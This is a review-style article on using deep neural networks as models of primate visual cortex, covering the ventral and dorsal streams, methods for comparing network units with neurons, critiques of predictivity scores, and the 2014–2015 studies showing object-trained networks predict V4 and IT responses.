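# Deep networks as models of biological vision: from object recognition to motion

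## The two visual pathways and the idea of a network trained on a task

Deep neural networks are computer models made of many layers of simple units, and since 2014 neuroscientists have used them to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to pictures. Most of the evidence comes from macaque monkeys. A researcher shows the animal a picture or a short film, counts how often a neuron fires, and tests whether a model can predict that count for pictures not used to build it. No model predicted responses in the higher visual areas well until Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues trained networks to name the objects in images and compared the networks' inner units with neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region essential for recognising objects. The units predicted the neurons' responses better than any earlier model, although the networks had been trained only on labelled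 pictures, not on neural data.

Other visual areas respond mainly to motion, and for years nobody knew whether the same approach would work there. In *Your head is there to move you around*, Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021) wrote that no model of the motion pathway that works directly from images yet explained its neurons as well as the object models explained theirs. This was partly because there were few recordings. Before Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) published the responses of 2,244 neurons to natural videos in *STSBENCH*, the largest such collection for the motion areas held 45 neurons, compared with thousands for the object areas.

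### The ventral and dorsal streams

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. Two chains of areas start there. The ventral stream runs through V4 to IT, in the temporal lobe, and supports object recognition. The dorsal stream runs through MT (the middle temporal area) and MST (the medial superior temporal area) to the parietal lobe and supports the perception of motion and space.

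Perry and Fallah (2014), in *Feature integration and object representations along the dorsal stream visual hierarchy*, describe what neurons in each area respond to. Each V1 neuron responds to edges at a particular orientation within a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. Some V1 neurons respond more when the edge moves one way than when it moves the opposite way, which is called direction selectivity. V4 neurons respond to angles and curves, and to colour as the viewer perceives it. IT neurons respond to complex shapes, to combinations of shape with colour or texture, and to faces and hands, and they keep doing so when the object changes position or size. MT neurons respond to the direction and speed of motion, and more than 90% of them are direction-selective. MST neurons, which receive their main input from MT, respond to large patterns of motion such as expansion and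 rotation. Neurons in the dorsal part of MST, MSTd, also carry information about the direction in which the animal is heading. Expansion occurs when an observer walks forward and the whole scene streams outwards, an effect called optic flow. A neuron needs a large receptive field to detect this, and *Modeling the development of cortical responses in primate dorsal ("where") pathway*, a modelling paper on MST, puts the receptive fields there at roughly 15 to 100 degrees across.

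Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed the idea of two streams in 1982, based largely on lesion experiments in monkeys. Baker and Kravitz (2024) retell the history in *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways*. In one test, the landmark task, a monkey earned a reward by choosing whichever of two covered food wells was closer to an object. In another, it had to choose between two objects by their appearance. Parietal damage impaired the landmark task, and temporal damage impaired the choice between objects. To show that both pathways begin in V1, the experimenters damaged V1 on one side of the brain and the parietal or temporal region on the other. Signals could then travel from the surviving V1 to the surviving higher region only by crossing between the hemispheres. Cutting the fibres that carry these signals across impaired performance, so the task must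 have depended on the route from V1.

Damage to MT has a more specific effect. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained monkeys to report whether a cloud of dots drifted up or down while a varying share of the dots jumped about at random. They measured the smallest share of dots that had to move together for the monkey to answer correctly 82% of the time. A small chemical lesion in MT raised this threshold three- to eightfold in the affected half of the visual field. It did not change the lowest contrast at which the monkey could judge the orientation of a stationary grating. The monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey recovered only partly after a complete lesion of MT on one side, which suggests that other areas can only partly compensate for the loss of MT.

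*The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (Zihl and Heywood, 2015) describes the human counterpart, a patient known as LM. After a haemorrhage on both sides of the brain in 1978, she could no longer see things move. People and cars were "suddenly here and then there", and tea looked frozen as she poured it, so she could not tell when the cup was full. Her acuity, colour vision, form perception and object recognition tested as normal. Damage to the ventral stream produces roughly the reverse. Baker and Kravitz recount the case of D.F., who could not report the orientation of a slot but turned her hand correctly to post a card through it. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner took this as evidence that the ventral stream serves perception and the dorsal stream serves action. In monkeys, lesions of IT most clearly impair fine discriminations between objects. The review *Object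 recognition in primates* notes that animals with nothing like a ventral stream manage coarser recognition.

The division is only approximate. MT connects with V4 and temporal regions as well as parietal ones, and Baker and Kravitz cite a connectivity analysis that grouped it with the early areas V1 to V3 rather than with the higher areas of either stream. They prefer to describe the pathways as two densely interconnected networks rather than two assembly lines. Some V4 neurons are direction-selective, and Burk and Sheinberg (2022), in *Neurons in inferior temporal cortex are sensitive to motion trajectory*, found that some IT neurons are sensitive to how a blurred shape moves. Freud, Behrmann and Snow (2020), in *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, review evidence that parietal areas respond to the shape, depth and orientation of objects even when the viewer plans no action.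 This complicates modelling MT, because an area that feeds both streams may not have a single function.

### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Their design borrows from what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in V1, and each layer repeats a few simple operations.

The first is filtering. A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, covering perhaps 7 by 7 pixels of an image 256 pixels wide. The network multiplies each pixel in the patch by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, so the sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. It applies the same filter at every position, which gives a map of where in the image that pattern occurs. Next comes a nonlinearity, usually one that replaces negative sums with zero. For a patch with pixel values x₁, x₂, … and a filter with weights w₁, w₂, …,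 the unit's output is

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is an adjustable offset. Without the nonlinearity a stack of layers would do no more than a single weighted sum. Pooling then replaces each group of neighbouring outputs by their maximum or their average, which makes the response depend less on exactly where the pattern lies. Many networks also rescale the outputs to a standard range.

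Each layer takes the previous layer's maps as input, so later filters detect combinations of the patterns found by earlier ones, and each unit depends on a larger region of the image than the units below it. Receptive fields grow along the ventral stream in much the same way. The final layer produces one score for each object category.

Training sets the weights. They usually start at random. The network processes a batch of labelled images, and a formula called the loss measures how far its scores are from the right answers. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss L would change with each weight, and the weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

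w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After a great many batches the network classifies well, with filters that no researcher chose.

This takes many labelled pictures. They came from ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million internet photographs that crowd workers sorted into thousands of categories. "ImageNet-trained" now describes a network that learned to name the objects in those photographs. An ordinary network takes in one still photograph at a time and responds to it in the same way whatever frame came before it, so none of its units can be direction-selective in the way that MT neurons are. Networks for video avoid this limitation by extending each filter over several successive frames.

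### Three ways to model a visual area

Researchers can set a model's weights in three quite different ways.

In a hand-built model, the researcher chooses the filters from theory or physiology. A Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, describes fairly well what many V1 neurons respond to, and a drifting version is a reasonable start on MT. The choice is harder for V4 and IT, because nobody can say in advance which filters those higher areas should have. HMAX, a layered model whose designers matched its parameters to known biology, reproduced IT neurons' tolerance to changes in an object's position and size but failed to match the pattern of IT activity across a varied set of images.

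A network fitted end to end learns all its weights from recorded neural responses, but the supply of such data is limited. By 2016, electrode arrays could record responses to around 10,000 images, while a deep network has well over 100,000 weights and an old rule of thumb calls for ten training examples per weight. Early attempts in V4 and IT fitted the recordings they were trained on but predicted responses to new images poorly. The method has worked better in simpler systems. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, point to its success with the salamander retina and the early visual cortex of the mouse. Larger recordings may be improving its results in primates too, since end-to-end networks were the best predictors of MT and MST responses that Trepka and colleagues tested.

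A task-optimised network gets around the shortage because its weights come entirely from training on a task, such as naming objects, for which millions of examples exist. The researcher then freezes these weights and fits only a readout, a weighted sum of the network's units, to each neuron's responses.

When a hand-built model predicts a neuron's responses, that supports the theory its author wrote into it. An end-to-end network that predicts them well shows that a network of that size can compute the response, but not why the brain computes it. Only the task-optimised network comes with a proposed explanation, which is that the area responds as it does because of what the animal has to do. This explanation is indirect. In a book chapter on the subject, Yamins calls the implications for understanding neural mechanisms "subtle", because these networks are products of optimisation and lack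 the intuitive simplicity of hand-crafted models.

### The argument for training on a task

In *Eight Open Questions in the Computational Modeling of Higher Sensory Cortex*, Yamins and DiCarlo (2016) state the general hypothesis that selecting biologically plausible networks for high performance on a task that matters to the animal will produce a detailed model of the brain areas that support that task.

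1. Evolution and experience shaped the area's responses to serve some task.
2. A network of a suitable kind, trained until it does that task well, will arrive at internal responses similar to the area's.
3. A weighted sum of the network's units will therefore predict the area's neurons, including their responses to images that nobody used to fit the sum.

The boldest claim is that network and brain will converge on similar solutions. This isn't guaranteed, because two systems can do the same job in different ways. The usual defence is that hard tasks have few solutions. Recognising a chair from any angle, at any size and in any light is so difficult that any system that learns to do it efficiently may have to do it in much the same way. On this view, an easy task would be useless for modelling because too many different networks could perform it. Even for object recognition, convergence seems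 to have limits. Linsley and colleagues report that, past a certain accuracy, networks that recognise objects better have predicted IT responses worse.

The claim that one task shaped the area can also be disputed. Baker and Kravitz object that most deep networks are uniform, one-directional hierarchies trained on a single task, often recognition, whereas each visual area exchanges signals with many others and contributes to several kinds of behaviour. They doubt that such networks can capture how visual cortex is organised without including more of its anatomy and functions.

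We can infer the neurons' task from how well a trained network predicts their responses only if networks trained on other tasks predict them less well. For IT the evidence is mixed. Linsley and colleagues recall that a network trained on object classification matched neural responses better than one fitted end to end, which seemed to make object classification a guiding principle for the organisation of V4 and IT. But self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels, have also done well, and they say this makes the story "less clear cut". A good test therefore compares networks trained on several tasks and keeps the architecture as constant as possible.

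### Three senses of transfer

Whether the 2014 result "transfers" to motion can mean three things, and an answer to one of them settles little about the others.

The narrowest sense concerns the ImageNet-trained network itself. One can show it the frames of a film, fit a readout to its units and measure how well it predicts neurons in MT. It might do better than one would expect of a network that processes each frame separately, since MT is close to the early visual areas in the wiring and the lower layers of these networks resemble V1. A poor result would not be very surprising, and it would not be evidence against training a different network on a more suitable task.

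To apply the method to the dorsal stream, researchers pick a task that the stream might plausibly serve, train a new network on video, and compare its responses with those of the neurons. Yamins and DiCarlo cite some encouraging early work from outside vision, in which networks trained to recognise words predicted brain-imaging responses in auditory cortex. For motion, Mineault and colleagues trained a network to estimate an agent's own movement from what the agent would see in a simulated environment. The network's responses accounted well for recordings from the dorsal stream, while networks trained to recognise actions in videos could not explain them.

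The most ambitious inference from such a model is that the brain area is optimised for the task the network was trained on. Trepka and colleagues describe the self-motion study as having concluded this about the dorsal stream. The study's own abstract contains only the weaker claim that an ecologically relevant training goal "can account for" the properties of dorsal neurons. That claim would remain true even if a network trained on another, untried goal accounted for the same properties equally well.

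## How a network's units are compared with neurons

Two laboratories can score the same prediction of a neuron's responses by different methods and publish quite different numbers. Every score also depends on the readout fitted from the network's units to the neuron, and some critics think this fitting gives poor models scores that are too high.

### The fitted readout

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) laid out a procedure that many later studies have followed. It used recordings that Najib Majaj and colleagues had made with electrode arrays in two macaques, from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The monkeys passively watched 2,560 grey-scale images, each showing one object, such as a car or a face, at a random position, size and angle on a natural background. They saw each image for 100 milliseconds, about 50 times over the experiment. A site's response to an image was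 its firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, averaged over the repeats.

The experimenter then feeds the same images to the network and records the output of every unit in one layer. A layer can have hundreds of thousands of units, so Schrimpf and colleagues first reduce it to 1,000 principal components, the weighted combinations of units that vary most from image to image. A linear readout connects these to each site:

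y = Xw + ε,

where y lists the site's responses to the images, X has one row per image and one column per component (or per unit, if the experimenter skips the reduction), w holds the weights to be found, and ε is noise in the recording.

If X has more columns than rows, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and most of them predict new images badly. Some restraint on the weights is therefore necessary. Ridge regression chooses the w that minimises

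‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²,

so that large weights count against a solution, and α sets how heavily. Partial least squares, the Brain-Score method, instead looks for a few combinations of columns that vary together with the neural responses (25 in this case) and fits only those. The choice between them seems to matter little. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, ran ridge regression on 32 networks and got nearly the same ranking as Brain-Score's method gives.

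The experimenter fits the weights on some of the images and uses them to predict responses y′ to the rest. The score for one site is the correlation between prediction and measurement over those held-out images:

r = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(y′ᵢ − ȳ′) / √(Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σ(y′ᵢ − ȳ′)²).

Schrimpf and colleagues repeat this for several divisions of the images, take the median over sites each time, and average the medians. They use the median because scores rarely follow a normal distribution across sites.

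Most studies compare every layer with the recorded neurons and report the best match. That is reasonable when nobody knows in advance which layer should correspond to inferior temporal cortex (IT), but a network with 150 layers has many more chances of scoring well by chance than a network with eight, unless the experimenter picks the layer on one set of images and scores it on another.

### The noise ceiling

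A neuron rarely fires the same number of spikes when the same picture appears twice. Averaging over repeats removes only some of this variation, and no model whose only input is the picture can predict the rest.

To measure the problem, the experimenter splits the repeats of each image into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across images. Each half contains only half the data, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the result upwards to estimate the reliability ρ of the full average:

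ρ = 2r_half / (1 + r_half).

If the halves correlate at 0.56, the reliability is about 0.72. This means that 72% of the variance in the averaged responses depends on the picture and 28% is noise. A perfect model would predict the first part exactly and would still correlate with the recorded averages at only √0.72, or 0.85. That is the noise ceiling. To correct for it, one divides the model's correlation by the ceiling:

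r_corrected = r / √ρ.

The share of explainable variance that a network captures is r²/ρ, where r is the correlation between its predictions and a site's mean responses, and ρ is the reliability of those responses. If r is 0.6 and ρ is 0.72, the network explains 0.6², or 36%, of all the variance, and 0.36/0.72, or 50%, of the variance that any model could explain.

The same fit could be reported as 0.60, 0.36, 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the convention, and all of these conventions are in use. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) divided a rank correlation by each neuron's noise ceiling and took the median. For MT and MST, Trepka and colleagues discarded every neuron with a reliability of 0.5 or less, then reported the uncorrected variance explained on 40 test videos, averaged over the remaining neurons. A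 corrected score of 0.5 for IT and an uncorrected score of 0.3 for MT and MST therefore don't show that models of IT are better.

Correcting for reliability matters most when scores are compared between brain areas or laboratories. A model that captures half the explainable variance everywhere gets an uncorrected score of 0.45 where reliability is 0.9, but only 0.20 where it is 0.4. The correction divides both models' scores for a given neuron by the same number, so it cannot change which model does better on that neuron, but it can change which has the higher median across neurons. For very unreliable neurons, a small error in ρ changes the corrected score a great deal, which is one reason to discard those neurons.

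Trepka and colleagues also restrict the readout more than Brain-Score does. A layer of a video network has several feature channels, each repeated over successive frames and over a grid of positions. They fit one set of weights for channels and frames and another for positions, and multiply the two to get the weight for each combination. For a layer with 64 channels, 5 frames and a 20 by 20 grid, this takes 720 weights per neuron, compared with 128,000 if each combination had its own. The method assumes that a neuron responds to the same features throughout its receptive field.

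### Brain-Score as a shared test

Brain-Score is also a public platform, where anyone can submit a network and see how it ranks. The original score averaged a network's predictivity for V4, its predictivity for IT, and a measure of how well its errors matched human errors. Schrimpf and colleagues note that averaging without rescaling may give too little weight to a test on which all networks score alike. As early as 2018, they found that ImageNet accuracy was only weakly linked to the overall score among the most accurate networks.

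Two years later, *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) set out the reasoning behind the platform. It distinguished a benchmark from a data set, since a benchmark also includes the steps for repeating the experiment on a model and a fixed formula for comparing the results. A model must accept images or films as input, not a list of stimulus properties, and be able to attempt the behavioural tasks. Its modeller must commit to which layer stands for which brain area and to how many degrees of the visual field the input covers. These commitments make a model easier to refute, and committing to layers leaves the modeller less freedom to choose the best one afterwards. The 2020 version covered only the ventral stream, so it could not test models of MT.

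### Other kinds of comparison

Representational similarity analysis compares a network's units with neurons without using a readout. For every pair of stimuli i and j, the experimenter measures how differently the neurons respond, for example as the distance between the two patterns of firing, D_ij = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. The values for all pairs form a table. The network's units yield a table of the same size, and the score is the correlation between the two tables. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* used a rank correlation and 49 objects, which give a 49 by 49 table with 1,176 distinct pairs. It notes that the result is robust to rescaling or rotating the whole space of responses. The method has no weights to fit, so fitting cannot compensate for a poor model. But it counts every unit equally, so a network that contains all of IT's features along with many others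 will score badly, while a readout could ignore the extra ones. The method also cannot show whether any single unit resembles a neuron, since rotating the space mixes the units together without changing the distances.

Single units are what a comparison of tuning examines. The experimenter treats the network like an animal, shows it gratings or moving dots, and measures each unit's preferred direction, preferred speed or receptive field size. Direction selectivity, for instance, is often expressed as

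(R_pref − R_null) / (R_pref + R_null),

where R_pref is the response to the preferred direction and R_null the response to the opposite one. The question is then whether the spread of values across units matches the spread across neurons. This is the natural method for motion areas, where physiologists have decades of such measurements, and studies of MSTd rely on it heavily. Its drawback is that the researcher chooses which properties count. A network can match three histograms and still respond quite unlike neurons to a real scene.

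Some studies use both regression and a comparison of unit properties. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* compares models of mouse V1 by regression on responses to films. A network trained to predict upcoming frames reached a normalised correlation of 0.242, against 0.189 for a baseline fitted directly to the stimulus. The paper then compares the properties of the network's units and their connections with those of V1 neurons.

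Comparing a network's units directly with brain regions can give a different result from predicting those regions with weighted sums of network features. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* compares network units that respond mostly to faces, bodies or places with the regions of human cortex that do the same. The units lacked the stable response profiles of the matching regions, yet weighted sums of network features predict those regions. The experimenters fitted the weighted sums first without the category-selective units and then with only those units, and found that the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

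Behaviour gives another comparison, based on which pictures confuse people and which confuse the network. For Brain-Score's version, 1,472 people on a crowd-work site saw an image for 100 milliseconds and then chose between the right object and one of 23 others. The network's answer to "dog or bear?" comes from a classifier fitted to its features on other images, as p(dog) / (p(dog) + p(bear)). Both sets of answers become d′, a standard measure of sensitivity that allows for a bias towards one answer:

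d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate),

where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations. The experimenters then subtract the average for each pair of objects. Dogs may be harder to tell from bears than from zebras, and a model shouldn't earn credit merely for reproducing that. What remains is the difficulty of particular pictures, and the score is the correlation of these values between people and network, corrected for noise. A network that never makes a mistake cannot get full marks.

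### What a flexible readout can hide

A readout can combine 1,000 components in many ways, so it may predict a neuron well even if nothing in the network resembles that neuron. *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, an opinion paper, goes further, arguing that the field adopted neural predictivity as a stand-in for model quality and then overfitted to it. On this view, searching for the network with the best score mostly rediscovers which kinds of input suit linear regression. A retitled version, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, makes the same argument in somewhat milder words.

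The motivating case is grid cells, which lie outside the visual system. These neurons in the entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about. Other researchers had reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position predict mouse recordings from this region almost as well as recordings from other mice do. Rylan Schaeffer considers it highly improbable that anyone would have predicted grid cells from this training without already knowing of them. Schaeffer suggests that deep networks may score well because they give the regression a higher-dimensional set of inputs than rival models do.

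There is evidence that dimensionality matters in vision too. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured it with the quantity

ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the layer's responses along its i-th principal component. Three units that always rise and fall together have an effective dimensionality of 1, and three equally variable, unrelated units have one of 3. Across 568 network layers, those with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT better. This held among trained and untrained networks separately, and also when the comparison used the same layer in each network.

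Their simulations show how having more dimensions could help a network predict neurons. A model with one dimension can predict a neuron only if that dimension is exactly the right one, whereas a model with very many dimensions needs only some overlap with the brain. They acknowledge that high-dimensional networks should therefore predict neurons better even if the brain's own code is low-dimensional. But they don't regard the effect as a quirk of regression, because it also appeared in representational similarity analysis, which involves no fitting, and the high-dimensional networks were better at learning new object categories from 50 examples each.

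Canatar and colleagues dispute the correlation itself. They worked out what determines the error of a ridge readout, and the result splits it into separate contributions from each principal component of the network's responses:

error = Σ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p), with Eᵢ(p) proportional to 1 / (pλᵢ + κ)².

Wᵢ is the share of the neural variance that lies along component i, so it indicates whether the network and the neurons vary in the same directions. Eᵢ(p) reflects how much of that share the regression has not yet learned after p training images, and κ depends on the ridge penalty and all the λ values. The regression learns components with large λ quickly. Effective dimensionality depends only on the λ values, but prediction error also depends on the W values, and in these data effective dimensionality did not track prediction error well.

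The formula agreed closely with the errors measured in 516 network stages (R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT, 0.9 for V1 and V2). Canatar and colleagues also used it to calculate how well a hybrid network would predict IT if it had the λ values of an untrained network and the W values of the same network after training. The hybrid did about as well as the fully trained network. Training had therefore helped by turning the network's main directions of variation towards those of IT, not by adding dimensions. I think this is among the best replies to the claim that the scores reflect only the biases of regression, although it covers only one data set for IT.

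Elmoznino and Bonner had already responded to a similar finding from another group by arguing that dimensionality means different things in different architectures, so one should compare only networks of the same kind. The same argument would apply to the study by Canatar and colleagues, which mixed convolutional networks, transformers and recurrent models. The disagreement has not been resolved.

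Networks with the same score can make different kinds of error. Canatar and colleagues summarise the error terms WᵢEᵢ by their overall size R and the number of components D over which they spread, with error = R√D. A network with R = 0.1 and D = 25 has the same error as one with R = 0.25 and D = 4, but its error is spread thinly over many components instead of concentrated in a few. For V2, V4 and IT, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images differed from ordinary ones in R and D, though their scores were nearly equal. The formula also implies that the ranking of models can change with the number of training images, p, because components with small λ contribute only when p is large.

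### Stricter and two-way mappings

One remedy is to allow the readout less freedom. The strictest option pairs each unit with one neuron, but two monkeys would probably fail that test because their brains have different numbers of neurons. Soft matching relaxes the pairing to allow populations of different sizes. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding by experiment the kind of mapping needed to predict one animal's neurons from another's, then using the same kind between model and animal. Martin Schrimpf appealed to a similar standard in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025). Asked how one can rule out a superficial correlation, he compared the method to finding that two human brains have similar activity patterns.

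Linear readouts may be a stricter test than they look. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks with similar layered designs agree up to a linear map in adjacent layers, their individual units must also match, apart from order and scale. The proof assumes that the task is hard and that the networks use their nonlinearities. Roughly, a linear map can mix units within one layer, but the nonlinearity then acts on each unit separately, so most mixtures would break the agreement in the next layer. However, the theorem applies to representations that agree, and the best networks explain only about half the variance in IT.

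Another remedy is to reverse the regression and use the responses of IT neurons to predict the network's units, as Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and colleagues at York University in Toronto did. They used 1,320 images of ten objects and another 300 showing the same objects as outlines, drawings and other variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). *Reverse Predictivity* reports that networks which explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that IT could not predict. Mappings from one monkey to another worked equally well in both directions, so regression does not always produce this asymmetry. The units that IT could predict were also more useful for predicting behaviour.

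Electrodes sample a tiny part of IT, so even with this control, a unit that no recorded neuron helps to predict might have a counterpart among the unrecorded neurons there or in another visual area.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry during training. They combined the two directions in one score,

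2FR / (F + R),

where F is the variance explained from network to brain and R the variance explained from brain to network. It punishes imbalance: 50% one way and 12% the other gives about 19%. Their network learned from unlabelled ImageNet pictures, with an added penalty that controlled how steeply the variance fell from one principal component to the next. No neural data entered the training. With the steepest fall, reverse prediction rose from 12% to 29% and the combined score from about 20% to 31%, while forward prediction dropped somewhat.

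These networks also had lower effective dimensionality, which complicates the result. If forward regression favours networks with many dimensions, backward regression may well favour networks with few, because a layer that varies in only a few ways is easier to predict from almost anything. A higher backward score would then be no better evidence of similarity to the brain than a higher forward score. Reporting both scores at least shows when a gain on one comes with a loss on the other.

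### Better stimuli, and the case for prediction

Very different models may predict neural responses equally well partly because the test images resemble the training images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* fitted readouts from 38 networks to V4 responses and found that predictivity differed between images of objects on natural backgrounds and synthetic patterns containing no nameable object. A review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *Making Models Disagree to Learn How Brains Compute* (2026), recommends choosing stimuli for which competing models make different predictions.

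A harder test is to use a model to find an image that should drive a neuron in a chosen way, and then show that image to the animal. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed such a test for IT in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) summarise the outcome in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, writing that models that predict neurons well do not necessarily succeed in controlling them.

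Some researchers still defend prediction despite these criticisms. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that earlier models built around mathematically interpretable features consistently failed to predict neural activity on a large scale, and that accurate prediction is valuable in itself for brain-computer interfaces. There is also some evidence that high scores reflect more than a flexible readout. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 networks and found that those with more dimensions in common with other networks predicted IT better (r = 0.74). This would be hard to explain if the score rewarded any rich set of features equally.

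## Object-trained networks predict V4 and IT: the founding results

Four studies from 2014 and 2015 compared object-recognising networks with recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people, and made these networks the leading models of V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). Later findings have qualified many of their conclusions, especially the idea that networks that recognise objects better also model IT better.

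### A search through thousands of networks

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, first asked whether the networks that recognise objects well are also the ones that predict IT responses.

Two macaques viewed 5,760 rendered pictures of three-dimensional objects from eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds while electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Each object sat on a random natural scene, so a network could not guess "boat" from the water around it. In the hardest pictures, the object could turn to any angle, vary 2.5-fold in size and appear anywhere in the frame.

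The candidate networks were small, with one to three convolutional layers. Fifty-seven settings described each one, including the number of layers, the size of the receptive fields, the thresholds and the type of pooling. The individual filter weights were drawn at random from a range that was itself one of the settings.

The experimenters picked 2,016 networks at random, 2,043 through a search that favoured accuracy at sorting the pictures into the eight categories, and 1,876 through a search that favoured prediction of the IT sites. They scored every network on both measures. Categorisation accuracy correlated with IT prediction at r = 0.55 across the random networks, 0.78 across those from the accuracy search, and 0.80 across those from the IT search. The best networks from the accuracy search predicted IT as well as the best from the IT search, although the accuracy search used no neural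 data. The IT search, however, did not find the best categorisers.

A network's accuracy correlated much more strongly with how well it predicted IT responses than any single setting did. This makes it less likely that accuracy was standing in for something simpler, such as large receptive fields in the top layer.

### What the winning network learned from

If accuracy and IT prediction rise together, a much more accurate network should be a much better model of IT. The team built such a network, known as HMO, using a procedure called hierarchical modular optimisation. HMO was not trained on ImageNet, although people often describe this result as showing that ImageNet-trained networks predict IT.

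*Hierarchical Modular Optimization of Convolutional Networks Achieves Representations Similar to Macaque IT*, an earlier conference paper by Yamins, Hong and colleagues, describes how the network was built. Its task was to tell apart 36 everyday objects in 4,500 synthetic pictures, 125 per object. An automatic search first looked for single networks that did this well. It then combined several whose mistakes differed and repeated the search, counting only the pictures that the combined network still got wrong. A second round could stack further layers on top. The filters were always random templates, and the search adjusted only their mean and spread. "Trained on objects" therefore means that the search chose the architecture because it helped with recognition, a narrower sense than for later networks, in which backpropagation sets every weight.

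HMO had four layers, with 1,250 units in the top one. The objects used to select it belonged to entirely different categories from those shown to the monkeys, and the backgrounds differed too. To see whether its ability transferred, Yamins and colleagues trained the same kind of linear classifier on HMO's top units, the recorded IT sites, the V4 sites and several older models, and also tested people on the task. All of them did reasonably well when objects varied little in position, size and angle. At the highest level of variation, IT and HMO both did about as well as people. The V4 sites did much worse, and HMAX, the hand-built model of the ventral stream, did worse still, even though it had been trained on the test pictures.

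A linear readout from HMO's top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, almost twice as much as the best older model. HMAX did not predict IT significantly better than a model of V2, an area just after V1. Each layer of HMO predicted IT better than the one below it. The layer below the top predicted V4 best, explaining 51.7% of its explainable variance, against 34.1% for the V2 model.

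HMO predicted IT better than category labels alone could. Because IT neurons often prefer particular categories, the team tested a hypothetical model with perfect access to the label of every picture. It predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than HMO, and it barely predicted V4. HMO's success in predicting V4 is more surprising than its success with IT, because V4 sites show little preference for categories and the search had scored HMO only on its final answers. Its middle layer had still come to resemble a middle stage of the brain's visual processing.

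The authors went further and wrote that the results "suggest that a process of biological performance optimization directly shaped neural mechanisms". The experiment tests this claim about evolution and development only indirectly. It compared networks within one family on one kind of task, and about half of the explainable variance remained unexplained.

They argued that the missing half might matter little. By representational similarity, HMO's predictions of IT matched IT itself almost to the noise ceiling, and they inferred that much of what HMO missed at single sites was irrelevant to recognition. However, the predictions had already passed through a readout fitted to IT, and a follow-up from the same laboratory showed how much that step contributed.

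### The first ImageNet networks

Charles Cadieu, Ha Hong and colleagues published the follow-up, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, in December 2014. It added two networks that had attracted attention in computer vision. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained the first, AlexNet, on about 15 million ImageNet pictures in 22,000 categories and then on a further set with 1,000 categories. The second, by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, was an eight-layer network of similar design trained only on the 1,000-category set. The test used 1,960 pictures, 40 of each of 49 objects in seven categories.

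Comparing a network directly with a set of electrodes would be unfair, because a network's top layers have thousands of units that give the same output every time, whereas the arrays recorded from 168 noisy sites. Cadieu and colleagues therefore took 80 units from each network and 80 sites from each brain area, and added noise to the units to match the noise in the recordings. The added noise was, if anything, harsher than the real noise. They then measured how precisely an object's category could be read from each sample, using increasingly complex decoding rules. The Zeiler and Fergus network matched IT at every level of complexity, while AlexNet and HMO fell short of IT but beat V4. When the comparison used single neurons, which are noisier than multi-neuron sites, both networks trained on ImageNet beat IT.

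This comparison measures only how much category information a set of responses contains. Two systems could score equally and still respond very differently to individual pictures, so the team also fitted readouts to predict IT responses. The two ImageNet networks predicted IT better than HMO did, and about as well as the V4 recordings did. Although V4 supplies most of IT's input, the 128 recorded sites are a small sample of V4, and a fuller recording would presumably predict IT better.

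The network and the V4 sites also differed in which IT sites they predicted well. Across IT sites, the Zeiler and Fergus network's scores correlated at 0.96 with AlexNet's but at only 0.48 with those of the V4 sites. V4 may capture parts of the IT response that the networks miss, and vice versa.

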